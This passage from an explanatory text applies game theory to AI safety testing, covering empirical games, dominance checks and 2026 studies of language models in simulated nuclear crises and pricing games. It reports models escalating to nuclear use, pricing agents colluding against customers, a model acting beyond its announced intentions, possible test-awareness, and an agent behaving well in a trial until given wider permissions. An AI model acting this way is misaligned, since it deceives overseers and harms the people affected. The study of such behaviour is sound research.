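A small sample can easily miss rare disasters. A war that occurs once in 10,000 runs would be absent from all 5,500 runs more than half the time. Missing it hardly affects the average if the worst payoff really is −10. But if the payoff from war is really −50,000, war lowers the true average by 5, and a simulator that caps losses at −10 leaves out nearly all of that drop. Capping losses is especially risky when testing a dangerous policy.

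Thousands of games between the same two agents can show precisely how those agents behave, but the same training method with a different random seed might produce an agent that behaves differently. Evaluating the method therefore requires training many agents with different seeds.

### Verdicts that a new policy can overturn

Wellman and colleagues list three ways in which an empirical game can differ from the real one. Its payoffs are noisy, its simulator is only a model of the real situation, and it usually includes only some of the possible strategies. More simulation runs reduce the noise but don't fix the other two problems.

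Suppose the tester now adds a neighbour that is secretly arming for a surprise attack, and later adds a policy called Inspect, which trades only with neighbours that let it check their weapons.

| | Peaceful | Hostile | Arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 8 | −6 | −8 |
| **Fortify** | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| **Escalate** | 2 | −5 | 4 |
| **Inspect** | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Without Inspect, adding the arming neighbour makes Escalate undominated. Escalate earns at least 8 more against this neighbour than either alternative does, so the margin falls from 2 to −8. Escalate is then a best response to some beliefs, all of which give the arming neighbour a probability of at least one sixth. Adding Inspect makes Escalate dominated again, because Inspect beats it by at least 2 in every column.

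Adding opponents can only lower a policy's margin, so a finding that escalation is dominated might not hold against an opponent left out of the test. Adding alternatives can only raise the margin, so training a better policy could overturn a finding that escalation is undominated.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) tested pricing agents, including a seller that was a Q-learner that started from random estimates and adapted quickly. Luo and colleagues describe this seller as dominated in games against other Q-learners. Their published averages after 3,000 rounds support this, because an even mixture of two pretrained Q-learners earned more than this seller against all ten opponents. But the smallest advantage was only 0.005, which is too small to be certain about when the averages are rounded to two decimal places.

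They then placed the same seller among agents trained with another algorithm, UCB, which favours actions it has rarely tried. There the seller was part of a Nash equilibrium, which a strictly dominated strategy can never be. Discarding the seller after the first set of games would have meant missing this equilibrium.

The simulator may also record different payoffs from the ones the agent pursues. Suppose the agent that plays Escalate values a show of strength at 3 points, whoever the opponent is. In the original two-column table, Escalate's dominance margin falls from 2 to −1, so it is no longer dominated for that agent. A dominance test shows which policies would be foolish for an agent that wanted the recorded payoffs, but not whether a particular agent wants them.

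### Training new policies to widen the sample

Testers don't have to think of every new policy themselves. Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The method expands an empirical game automatically:

1. Start each side with a single policy that acts at random.
2. Estimate the payoff table for the current policies and use it to compute a mixture for each side, such as a Nash equilibrium.
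3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies, simulate the new pairings, and return to step 2 until training finds nothing better.

The method can still miss important strategies, as the earlier Stag Hunt shows. A random opponent escalates half the time, so the best response to it is to escalate. In the resulting pool of two policies, always escalating dominates playing randomly, because it gets 2 instead of 1 against a random opponent and 1 instead of −1.5 against one that always escalates. The next policy therefore trains only against escalation, the best response is again to escalate, and the process stops. It never produces a policy that always holds back, so the table doesn't contain the outcome in which both sides get 4.

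Later variants are designed to avoid such gaps. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) refers to several that optimize for diverse policies as well as strong ones. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write policies as programs, which a tester can read. Much of the research, including *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), concerns zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Wars and failed threats leave both sides worse off, so success in zero-sum games is weak evidence that a method will find the policies that matter in conflicts.

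PSRO can also keep dominated strategies. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Elie and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of PSRO for games with so many identical players that no individual affects the overall outcome. It finds that this version may recommend strictly dominated strategies when computing coarse correlated equilibria, the kind that let drivers in the earlier traffic game keep paying a useless fee.

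The dominated strategies come from the initial pool. Every policy that PSRO adds later is a best response to something, so it can't be strictly dominated. Muller and colleagues suggest either starting with policies known not to be dominated or deleting the initial policies after the first round and keeping only the best responses to them. They also prove that the problem disappears at convergence if the method computes correlated equilibria, which correspond to having no internal regret. These guarantees assume exact best responses, but deep reinforcement learning usually finds only approximate ones.

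The opposite problem may be more serious for a safety test. If PSRO adds only best responses, a dominated harmful policy will rarely appear in the table, so testers won't find out that it is dominated unless they add it deliberately.

Researchers could then use reinforcement learning to try to overturn the verdict. One search would train opponents against which the harmful policy does better than every alternative, and another would train alternatives that beat it against every opponent found so far. A verdict that still held after many such searches would deserve more confidence than one based on a few convenient policies. But failing to find an opponent against which the harmful policy does best doesn't prove that none exists.

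### Empirical games with language models

Luo and colleagues also built an empirical game for agents based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. In each of 50 rounds, two sellers chose among four prices. Each strategy combined a hint in the prompt with a record of earlier play. The "predict" hint was to work out the rival's strategy and respond to it, and the "robust" hint was to find a strategy that would be profitable even against a rival that had learned to respond to it.

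The table shows the first seller's average profit per round over 40 runs. For comparison, each seller makes 0.22 at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

| Hint and earlier opponent | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | vs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Predict, Tit-for-Tat** | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| **2. No hint, Q-learner** | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
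| **3. No hint, no history** | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **4. Robust, Q-learner** | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **5. Predict, copy of itself** | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| **6. Robust, copy of itself** | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The agents behind strategies 1 and 2 previously played opponents that reward cooperation and punish undercutting. When they play each other or copies of themselves, they earn close to the monopoly profit. Luo and colleagues found that the pure equilibria consist of these two strategies, and concluded that collusion can be a stable choice for rational users of such agents.

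They analysed equilibria rather than dominance, but their averages allow a rough test. Strategy 1 never earns less than strategies 3 to 6 against any opponent and sometimes earns more, so it weakly dominates all four. It doesn't strictly dominate any of them, because of ties. For example, no strategy earns more than 0.23 against strategy 3, which usually charges the competitive price. Neither strategy 1 nor strategy 2 is dominated, since each is the best response to the other.

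The strategies that harm customers are therefore safe from elimination here, while the more competitive strategies come closest to being eliminated. This is the opposite of Nisan and Zerah's result, because these agents choose plans for 50 rounds and can punish a rival that undercuts them. Many of the agents' notes mention triggers and punishment, and most of the agents' strategies resemble the conditional strategy in the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

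The evidence is too noisy for firm conclusions. With 40 runs in each of 36 cells, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the averages are within about 0.11 of the true values, which is nearly the whole gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The actual uncertainty is much smaller. The reported 95 per cent interval for strategy 1, averaged over all six opponents, is about ±0.006. Individual cells are less certain, though, and many of the differences in the table are only 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers also selected the six strategies from 24, and left out those based on the smaller GPT-5 nano because it nearly always settled on the competitive price.

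In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of language model as the strategy. They ran six models against each other in four games where individual and collective interests conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a public good, and told each model to maximise its own points. Except for the older GPT-4o, the models almost never cooperated in any of the games.

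Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs to see which models users would eventually adopt. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the population's average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single-round games and rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the same players met repeatedly. The pressure to choose agents with higher payoffs therefore worked against cooperation in single-round games but favoured it in repeated ones.

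The models' rankings also depended on their opponents. In a public-goods game in which players could agree to pay each other, Qwen3-30B, a small open model, ranked second when all six models were equally common but second to last after the population had adapted. Because performance against one mix of opponents can be a poor guide to performance against another, a dominance test checks each column of the payoff table separately.

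In these experiments, GPT-4o sometimes identified an action as dominant but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". A test that correctly identified the dominated action from the recorded payoffs would not have predicted these choices.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and they warn that individual results may not be statistically significant. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 3, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent margin of about 2.4 either side of a single combination's average payoff. They base their conclusions on totals across many games, which can show general patterns but can't establish that one model does better than another against every opponent.

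Neither experiment reports testing whether its language-model agents' strategies were dominated. Luo and colleagues did exclude some Q-learning strategies as strictly dominated after preliminary experiments, but those strategies were unprofitable rather than dangerous. No published study appears to have tested whether a trained agent's policy of escalating or making threats is dominated. Cost is probably one obstacle. Luo and colleagues limited their language models to four prices because of the fees for running them, and a five-by-five table with the precision described earlier would take 138,000 complete games.

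## How language models choose in simulated conflicts

Researchers have often put language models in simulated conflicts and recorded their choices. The results show whether the models avoid dominated actions, and give some hints about whether they escalate because of what they expect the other side to do.

The models in these experiments read a description of a conflict, including the payoffs, and chose an action. Unlike the trained agents described earlier, they did not learn from the payoffs.

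In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented nations, and Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, report that most models in the first study escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that those in the second could be more aggressive than the experts. Developers have since replaced those models, so the evidence from 2026 is more useful.

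### Restraint in six kinds of game

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions (2,009 in an earlier version). In one story, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead with the weapons, while a rival faces the same choice. Each model played against itself, reading each story once from each side.

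The stories come from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 604 of the entries as involving several parties with their own interests, and matched each of these to one or more of six simple games. It then wrote a story and a payoff table for each match, graded the stories for realism and fit, and rejected about 15 per cent of them. In the main test, the models were given the stories without the payoff numbers.

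A separate program found that 1,530 of the payoff tables had the features it checked for. Two members of the research team also sorted 30 stories into the six games and agreed on 26. Their agreement shows that they interpreted the stories in similar ways, but it doesn't establish that they recognised the intended game.

A model's score is the share of stories in which its two answers produced the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, both sides must hold back to reach that total, so a model choosing at random would score 0.25.

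| Game | Stories | Mean score | Is the harmful action dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 490 | 0.47 | No, it is dominant |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 0.77 | No |
| **Stag Hunt** | 317 | 0.57 | No |
| **Coordination** | 180 | 0.80 | Neither action is harmful in itself |
| **Battle of the Sexes** | 141 | 0.47 | Neither action is harmful in itself |
| **No Conflict** | 28 | 1.00 | Yes |

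In Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, the players do badly only if their choices don't match. The last column follows from the payoff orderings that Cobben and colleagues specified for each game. No Conflict, the only game with a dominated harmful action, accounts for less than 2 per cent of the stories.

That percentage doesn't measure how often real dangers have this structure. Cobben and colleagues chose the six games, left out six related ones, and included No Conflict only to check that the models could handle an easy case. They also started from a list of risks, which is unlikely to include many situations where everyone's interests align.

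We would expect the perfect score in No Conflict from models that avoid dominated actions, but it is weak evidence that they avoid them because they are dominated. The same choice is best for the player, for the other side and for both together, so a selfish model and a generous one would behave identically. The program that checked the payoffs was also too lenient here, because it confirmed only that one outcome was best for both players, which is also true of a Stag Hunt.

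In the Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back is strictly dominated, so a model that eliminated dominated strategies would never hold back. Yet Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, reached mutual restraint in 98 per cent of the stories based on this game, compared with 2 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude may have given weight to other people in the stories, such as patients or the public, or it may have learned in training to recommend cooperation.

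Beliefs about the other player could explain more in the Stag Hunt and Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back in the Stag Hunt but escalate in Chicken. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which suggests that it often pursued its own side's interest, but it scored 0.85 in the Stag Hunt and 0.91 in Chicken. It might have expected the other player to behave differently in those two games, or treated the crash in Chicken as too bad to risk. Cobben and colleagues didn't ask the models what they expected, so the scores don't show whether either explanation is right.

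GPT-5.2 scored 0.59 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.31 in the Stag Hunt. It held back more reliably in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where restraint is never a best response, than in the Stag Hunt, where restraint is a best response if the other player can be trusted to hold back too. Neither a simple desire to cooperate nor self-interest easily explains this pattern.

### Showing the payoffs

Cobben and colleagues also added the numerical payoffs to the stories. Across 14 models, the share of Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories that ended in a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6.

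The changes varied widely between models. Scores for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models fell by 15 to 30 points, while those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two others hardly changed. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the numbers, an average of 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas ended in mutual defection. This agrees with the very low cooperation that Tewolde and colleagues found in single-round games with abstract payoffs.

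A best responder should make the same choice however its payoffs are described. That the models' choices change with the description therefore suggests that a story adds considerations the payoff table leaves out, or that numbers prompt a different way of answering. If numbers have this effect, an agent that behaves well in ordinary conversation might behave worse once a developer connects it to software that presents every decision as a table of expected gains.

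The models' written reasoning somewhat supports this. In an analysis of 12,255 reasoning records from four models, appeals to maximising payoffs appeared 27 percentage points more often when the outcome was worse for the two sides together. Appeals to total welfare appeared 21 points more often when the outcome was best. These are only correlations, and written reasoning may not reveal what caused a choice. The researchers also added contracts, messages and mediators. All of these raised the average score, but some made the game of Chicken more dangerous.

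### A nuclear crisis over many turns

In real crises, both sides have time to respond to each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated such crises by having Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model went through the same steps before it could see the other's move:

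1. It assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action and gave its confidence in the forecast.
3. It announced an intention, which could be false, and chose an action.

The models chose from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 to 1,000. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces.

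The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation, as a percentage of its 14 appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Threat of strategic attack (850 or above) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

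The second column may slightly overstate the use of weapons because it counts every action scored at 450 or above, including threats against cities by models that had not yet fired anything. Even so, the models treated limited nuclear strikes as an ordinary way to pressure an opponent.

In two games of the same scenario, about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic attack in a game that lasted 16 turns. Games with several rationalizable strategies allow this kind of variation. But the models also differ in their dispositions, so the contrast doesn't prove that their expectations of each other caused it.

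### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. In its six appearances without a deadline, its median peak on the scale was 175, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use once, and it lost all four games against other models. In its eight appearances with a deadline, its median peak was 900, it reached that level every time, and it won six of eight games.

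Game theory offers two reasons why a deadline might make escalation more likely. First, restraint can be worthwhile because of its effect on later rounds, and there are none after the last turn. Second, a deadline can turn a small deficit into total defeat, which lowers the payoff from holding back and so makes escalation a best response to a wider range of beliefs about the opponent. In explaining a nuclear strike at one deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", which fits both reasons.

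However, Payne's games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, defeat meant the end of the government, and in another, the enemy was supposedly about to launch a nuclear attack. Those stakes could have encouraged escalation even without a time limit. The models also knew that the games without deadlines would stop after 40 turns.

Accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing its choice with one up to three steps higher. Only the affected model was told that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 chose actions scored at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. A few of Payne's footnotes describe the raised actions as GPT-5.2's own choices, but Payne states clearly in the main text that they were not. Gemini started the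 third war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent attack.

Claude never went beyond 850, which Payne interprets as a firm limit. But 850 is only two steps below all-out war. If an accident was equally likely to add one, two or three steps, each turn at that level carried a risk of war of between 3 and 10 per cent. Claude chose or reached 850 ten times, so the combined risk would be about 29 to 65 per cent. Schelling described this danger in brinkmanship, and Claude avoided all-out war partly through luck.

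### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 actions involved conceding something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model used any of them. The most accommodating action they took was returning all forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of cases. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

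The rules of the simulation offer a simpler explanation. The side with the higher action gains territory, so a concession always loses more territory that turn than returning to the starting positions, whatever the opponent chooses. If territory in the current turn were all that mattered, every conceding action would be strictly dominated. Conceding could help only if it made the opponent more peaceful later, and the scenarios gave the models reason to expect the opposite. In the scenario about allies, for example, they were told that backing down would cause the allies to defect.

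The rule on territory favours the most extreme action available, but the models' average choice was about 200 or lower on a scale that reaches 1,000, so territory can't have been the only factor in their choices. The models limited their escalation to some extent but did not go below the starting position. If a model made no concessions in a simulation that rewarded compromise, that would be much stronger evidence of a bias in training.

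### Whether forecasts explain escalation

In Payne's simulations, each model recorded what it expected its opponent to do before it acted, so the forecasts could be used to test whether beliefs drive escalation. Payne's analysis concentrates on their accuracy. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. These figures don't show whether a model that expected an attack was more likely to launch one.

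On average, Gemini overestimated how far its opponents would go, which Payne thinks may explain its aggression. GPT-5.2 underestimated how far its opponents would go, and it held back in games without a deadline. Both models fit the pattern of the Stag Hunt, but Claude doesn't, because it threatened strategic attack more often than the others even though its forecasts had almost no bias. Three models are too few to separate the effect of their beliefs from the effects of their other differences.

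The models' reasoning differed from one decision to another. Just before its strike in the scenario about the government's survival, GPT-5.2 wrote out of fear that it needed to weaken a nuclear move it thought likely. In the same game, Gemini judged that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and decided to call the bluff, which fits the hope in Chicken that the opponent will surrender. Claude explained one large escalation by citing its territorial losses, which matter whatever the opponent does next.

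This variety would complicate a statistical test on Payne's published results. A model that escalates out of fear should escalate more when it forecasts aggression, while one that escalates out of hope should escalate less. If a researcher combined all the turns, the two effects could cancel out and make beliefs look irrelevant. The test would have to separate situations that resemble a Stag Hunt from those that resemble Chicken, and control for who was winning and how many turns remained.

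The prompts also required each model to explain its action by comparing it with its forecast, so a model might have chosen an action partly because it would be easy to justify. In a better experiment, researchers would tell a model that, according to reliable intelligence, the chance of attack is 5 per cent. They would then repeat the question with higher figures and see whether the model changes its choice near the threshold belief.

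The models issued 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 27 per cent of cases, so a model that expected most opponents to back down would have been wrong. We can't tell whether the threats made de-escalation more or less likely without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they hadn't been threatened.

Announced intentions weren't reliable either. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle of the scale, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Claude behaved much like Baliga and Sjöström's false doves, although its opponents could see its record and still didn't adjust.

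### Different answers to the same question

A model that best responds to a fixed belief should also choose the same option each time it is asked, as long as one option is clearly best.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight language models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on whether to escalate. It could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers used different real countries as the state and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

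Among escalation answers, the share with a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. These figures combine threats with use, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, but also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9 per cent, and a single average score for aggressiveness would hide that it ranked highest on both.

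All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. An answer therefore matched the model's most common choice for that question at most 82 per cent of the time. When Cobben and colleagues repeated some of their stories, the figure was 92 per cent.

Part of the difference may come from the format. Choosing among five options leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between two, and Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options every time. Order affects some models. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in their Coordination stories, scores fell by 10.5 points on average. If a recommendation about nuclear weapons depends on which option comes first, it isn't a best response to any belief about the enemy.

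A rational player can choose at random, but only among options with equal expected payoffs, and it is unlikely that more than half the questions had such a tie. A model might instead reach a different belief each time it works through the problem. It might also pick better options more often without always picking the best. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by repeating the question unless they also record what the model expected.

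This inconsistency can give a rational opponent a reason to attack first. In the earlier Stag Hunt, when Ben had a 20 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason, Anna's best response was to attack. A model that escalates unpredictably in one run out of five would put its opponent in Anna's position.

Even rare choices also become likely over enough decisions. If a model recommended using nuclear weapons 1.9 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, it would probably do so at least once in 40 decisions. Showing that this recommendation was dominated would offer little protection, because dominance rules out an action only for agents that reliably avoid inferior actions.

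A tester can still build an empirical game by treating the whole model as a strategy that sometimes randomises. But the tester can't take one answer as evidence of a settled strategy or of the belief behind it.

Some changes in the models' answers may be reasonable. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and Jensen and colleagues accept that different countries may have good reasons to act differently. Three models chose nuclear options more often when given extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. A threat to survival changes the stakes, so a best responder might react to it. Mentioning a strike that was already among the options should not affect a best responder, but the sentences always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

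### Role-play, prompts and invented payoffs

Critics could reasonably object that the models were acting out a part. Payne described one leader as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, and some of the reckless statements in the results closely match that description. He replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. The roles are therefore unlikely to explain the differences between models, but they could still have made all three more aggressive.

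The scenarios also pushed towards escalation. In the one about an imminent attack, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The prompt therefore supplied both a belief and payoffs that make attacking the best response for a model that accepts them. Gemini launched, which shows that it followed this logic, but not that it would invent such a threat by itself. Claude received the same warning but began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence had significant gaps. So the prompt did not determine the result, and a model's willingness to question what it is told may be an important safeguard.

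Models might also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another language model check 2,666 reasoning records for signs that the models had realised this, and it found them in only nine. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

GPT-5.1 invented the payoffs behind the stories, so Cobben and colleagues recalculated the scores with 1,000 alternative sets that kept each player's outcomes in the same order. The ranking of the models barely changed. In Chicken, however, the new payoffs often changed which outcome had the highest total, and this alone lowered the overall scores by an average of 8 points. The high score for Chicken is therefore less secure than those for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

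Nuclear war is harder to value because Payne's simulation records territory and military losses but doesn't assign a number to the harm of millions of deaths. Without that number, we can't calculate a threshold belief for a nuclear strike or say whether a strike was a best response. The models also had nothing of their own at stake. An agent trained with rewards for winning such a game might behave very differently from one that was only given the rules.

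Gemini 3 Flash's results are a reason not to draw general conclusions about any model. It was among the most restrained models in the Chicken and Stag Hunt stories, but in the simulation it was the only one to start a strategic nuclear war on purpose. A developer who had seen only its answers to the stories would have had little reason to expect this. The stories required one recommendation, while in the simulation it played a character against a rival over many turns, with a territorial score.

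The 2026 studies also can't show whether newer models are safer than those of 2024. They used new scenarios instead of repeating the old ones, so a change in behaviour could come from either the models or the tests. Even the language a model reasons in can affect its choices. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. A fair comparison would run the same scenarios and prompts, in the same languages, many times on both old and new models.

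## Reducing the fear of attack through verification and costly signals

An agent that attacks only out of fear will hold back once it has good reason to feel safe. In the Stag Hunt between armed rivals, it has good reason when the chance that its rival will attack is below the 1/6 threshold. In Chicken, the same reassurance would encourage an agent to attack, so the measures in this section suit only games in which fear drives escalation.

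Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ben is hostile. A hostile agent attacks no matter what it expects the other to do, while a peaceful one has the usual Stag Hunt payoffs. Even if Anna is sure that a peaceful Ben would hold back, she gets 1.6 on average by holding back and 2.4 by attacking, so she attacks.

### What an act of restraint reveals

Ben could try to change Anna's mind by giving up some of his weapons. Suppose 90 per cent of peaceful agents would do this, and 30 per cent of hostile ones would do it as a trick. Out of 1,000 agents like Ben, 700 are peaceful and 300 are hostile, so 630 peaceful agents and 90 hostile ones would partly disarm. Hostile agents make up 12.5 per cent of those 720. That is below the threshold, so she now does better to hold back.

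This calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule also applies when Ben does nothing. Of the 280 agents that keep all their weapons, 210 are hostile, so Anna's belief that Ben is hostile rises to 75 per cent. A peaceful agent that can't disarm, perhaps because it has another enemy, therefore seems more likely to be hostile than it did before anyone expected a signal.

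If Ben disarms, Anna's belief about whether he is hostile depends on how much more often peaceful agents disarm than hostile ones. The odds that he is hostile start at 3 to 7 and must fall below 1 to 5, so peaceful agents must be more than about 2.1 times as likely to disarm as hostile ones. If both kinds were equally likely to disarm, seeing Ben disarm would not change Anna's belief, however much he gave up by doing so.

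### Why the signal must cost hostile agents more

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his two-round model, each player chooses whether to cooperate, sees what the other did, and then chooses again. The first-round payoffs equal the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, which sets how much is at stake in the first round.

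We can apply the model to the Stag Hunt by assuming that agents are either peaceful or hostile. A peaceful agent gets 4 for mutual restraint and 3 for attacking a restrained rival, while a hostile agent gets 3 for mutual restraint and 4 for attacking. Their other payoffs are the same. Each agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is hostile. Suppose that peaceful agents hold back in the first round and hostile agents attack, and that everyone expects this.

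Peaceful and hostile agents both gain 2.1 on average in the second round if they hold back in the first. A peaceful agent gains because a peaceful rival will trust it, and a hostile agent gains because a peaceful rival that trusts it will be easy to attack. But a peaceful agent loses only 0.8α on average by holding back, while a hostile agent loses 2.2α because it gives up a chance to exploit its rival.

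The signal separates the two kinds if α is between about 0.95 and 2.6. With lower stakes, hostile agents would imitate peaceful ones at least some of the time. With higher stakes, peaceful agents wouldn't take the risk. If both kinds gave up the same amount by showing restraint, no value of α would separate them, because both would gain the same amount from it.

More mistrust requires a smaller first step. If each agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other is hostile, α must be between about 0.35 and 0.46. Kydd argues that a suitable range exists however little the players trust each other at the start.

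*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The results were in the direction the model predicted. Peaceful players sent fewer than 60 per cent of all cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

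However, they cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each player had a one in three chance of being peaceful, pairs of peaceful players ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time at intermediate stakes. Cooperation should also have been easier in the experiment than in the Stag Hunt between armed rivals, because the payoffs made it worthwhile for a peaceful player to cooperate unless the chance of betrayal exceeded 50 per cent.

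Reassurance faces further obstacles outside the laboratory. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender but not necessarily for an honest one. A sender who intends to keep a promise loses nothing by making it, even if others would punish a breach. But most of the reassurance signals researchers have proposed are costly for honest states too. For example, a state that disarms to calm one rival becomes more vulnerable to others.

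Yoder also argues that signals from a rising power are hard to trust. A hostile state that expects to grow stronger has reason to cooperate until it does, because revealing its aims early could provoke others into stopping its rise. An AI agent that expects wider permissions after a trial period would be in a similar position, so its good behaviour during the trial would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

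### How good an inspection must be

Anna could also inspect Ben. Suppose an inspection catches a hostile agent's preparations with probability d and never raises a false alarm. Ben then passes either because he is peaceful, which has probability 0.7, or because he is hostile and the inspection missed it, which has probability 0.3(1 − d). A clean result reassures Anna if

0.3(1 − d) / [0.3(1 − d) + 0.7] < 1/6.

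Multiplying out gives 1.5(1 − d) < 0.7, so d must be above about 53 per cent. An inspection can therefore be good enough even if it misses nearly half of all hostile preparations, but the required detection rate rises quickly with Anna's initial suspicion.

| Initial chance that Ben is hostile | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| **20%** | 20% |
| **30%** | 53% |
| **50%** | 80% |
| **60%** | 87% |

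False alarms raise the detection rate the inspection needs, because passing becomes weaker evidence that an agent is peaceful. If 10 per cent of peaceful agents fail, the inspection must catch 58 per cent of hostile ones instead of 53. False alarms also put peaceful agents at risk. With a detection rate of 60 per cent, an agent that fails has a 72 per cent probability of being hostile, so Anna would attack any agent that fails, including the 10 per cent of peaceful agents that fail by mistake.

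Two weak inspections can reassure Anna as much as one strong inspection. If each catches 40 per cent of hostile preparations, one clean result lowers her belief that such preparations are under way to about 20 per cent, and a second lowers it to about 13 per cent. The second figure assumes that the inspections fail independently, and the second inspection adds no information if the same hiding place defeats both.

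### Why one side's reassurance is not enough

Suppose instead that Ben knows Anna is peaceful, but she still thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is hostile. As in Schelling's model, Ben can predict that she will attack out of fear, so he attacks too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that in a game like this, conflict is the only equilibrium if either side's mistrust is above the threshold. Reassuring Anna helps only if Ben learns that she feels reassured.

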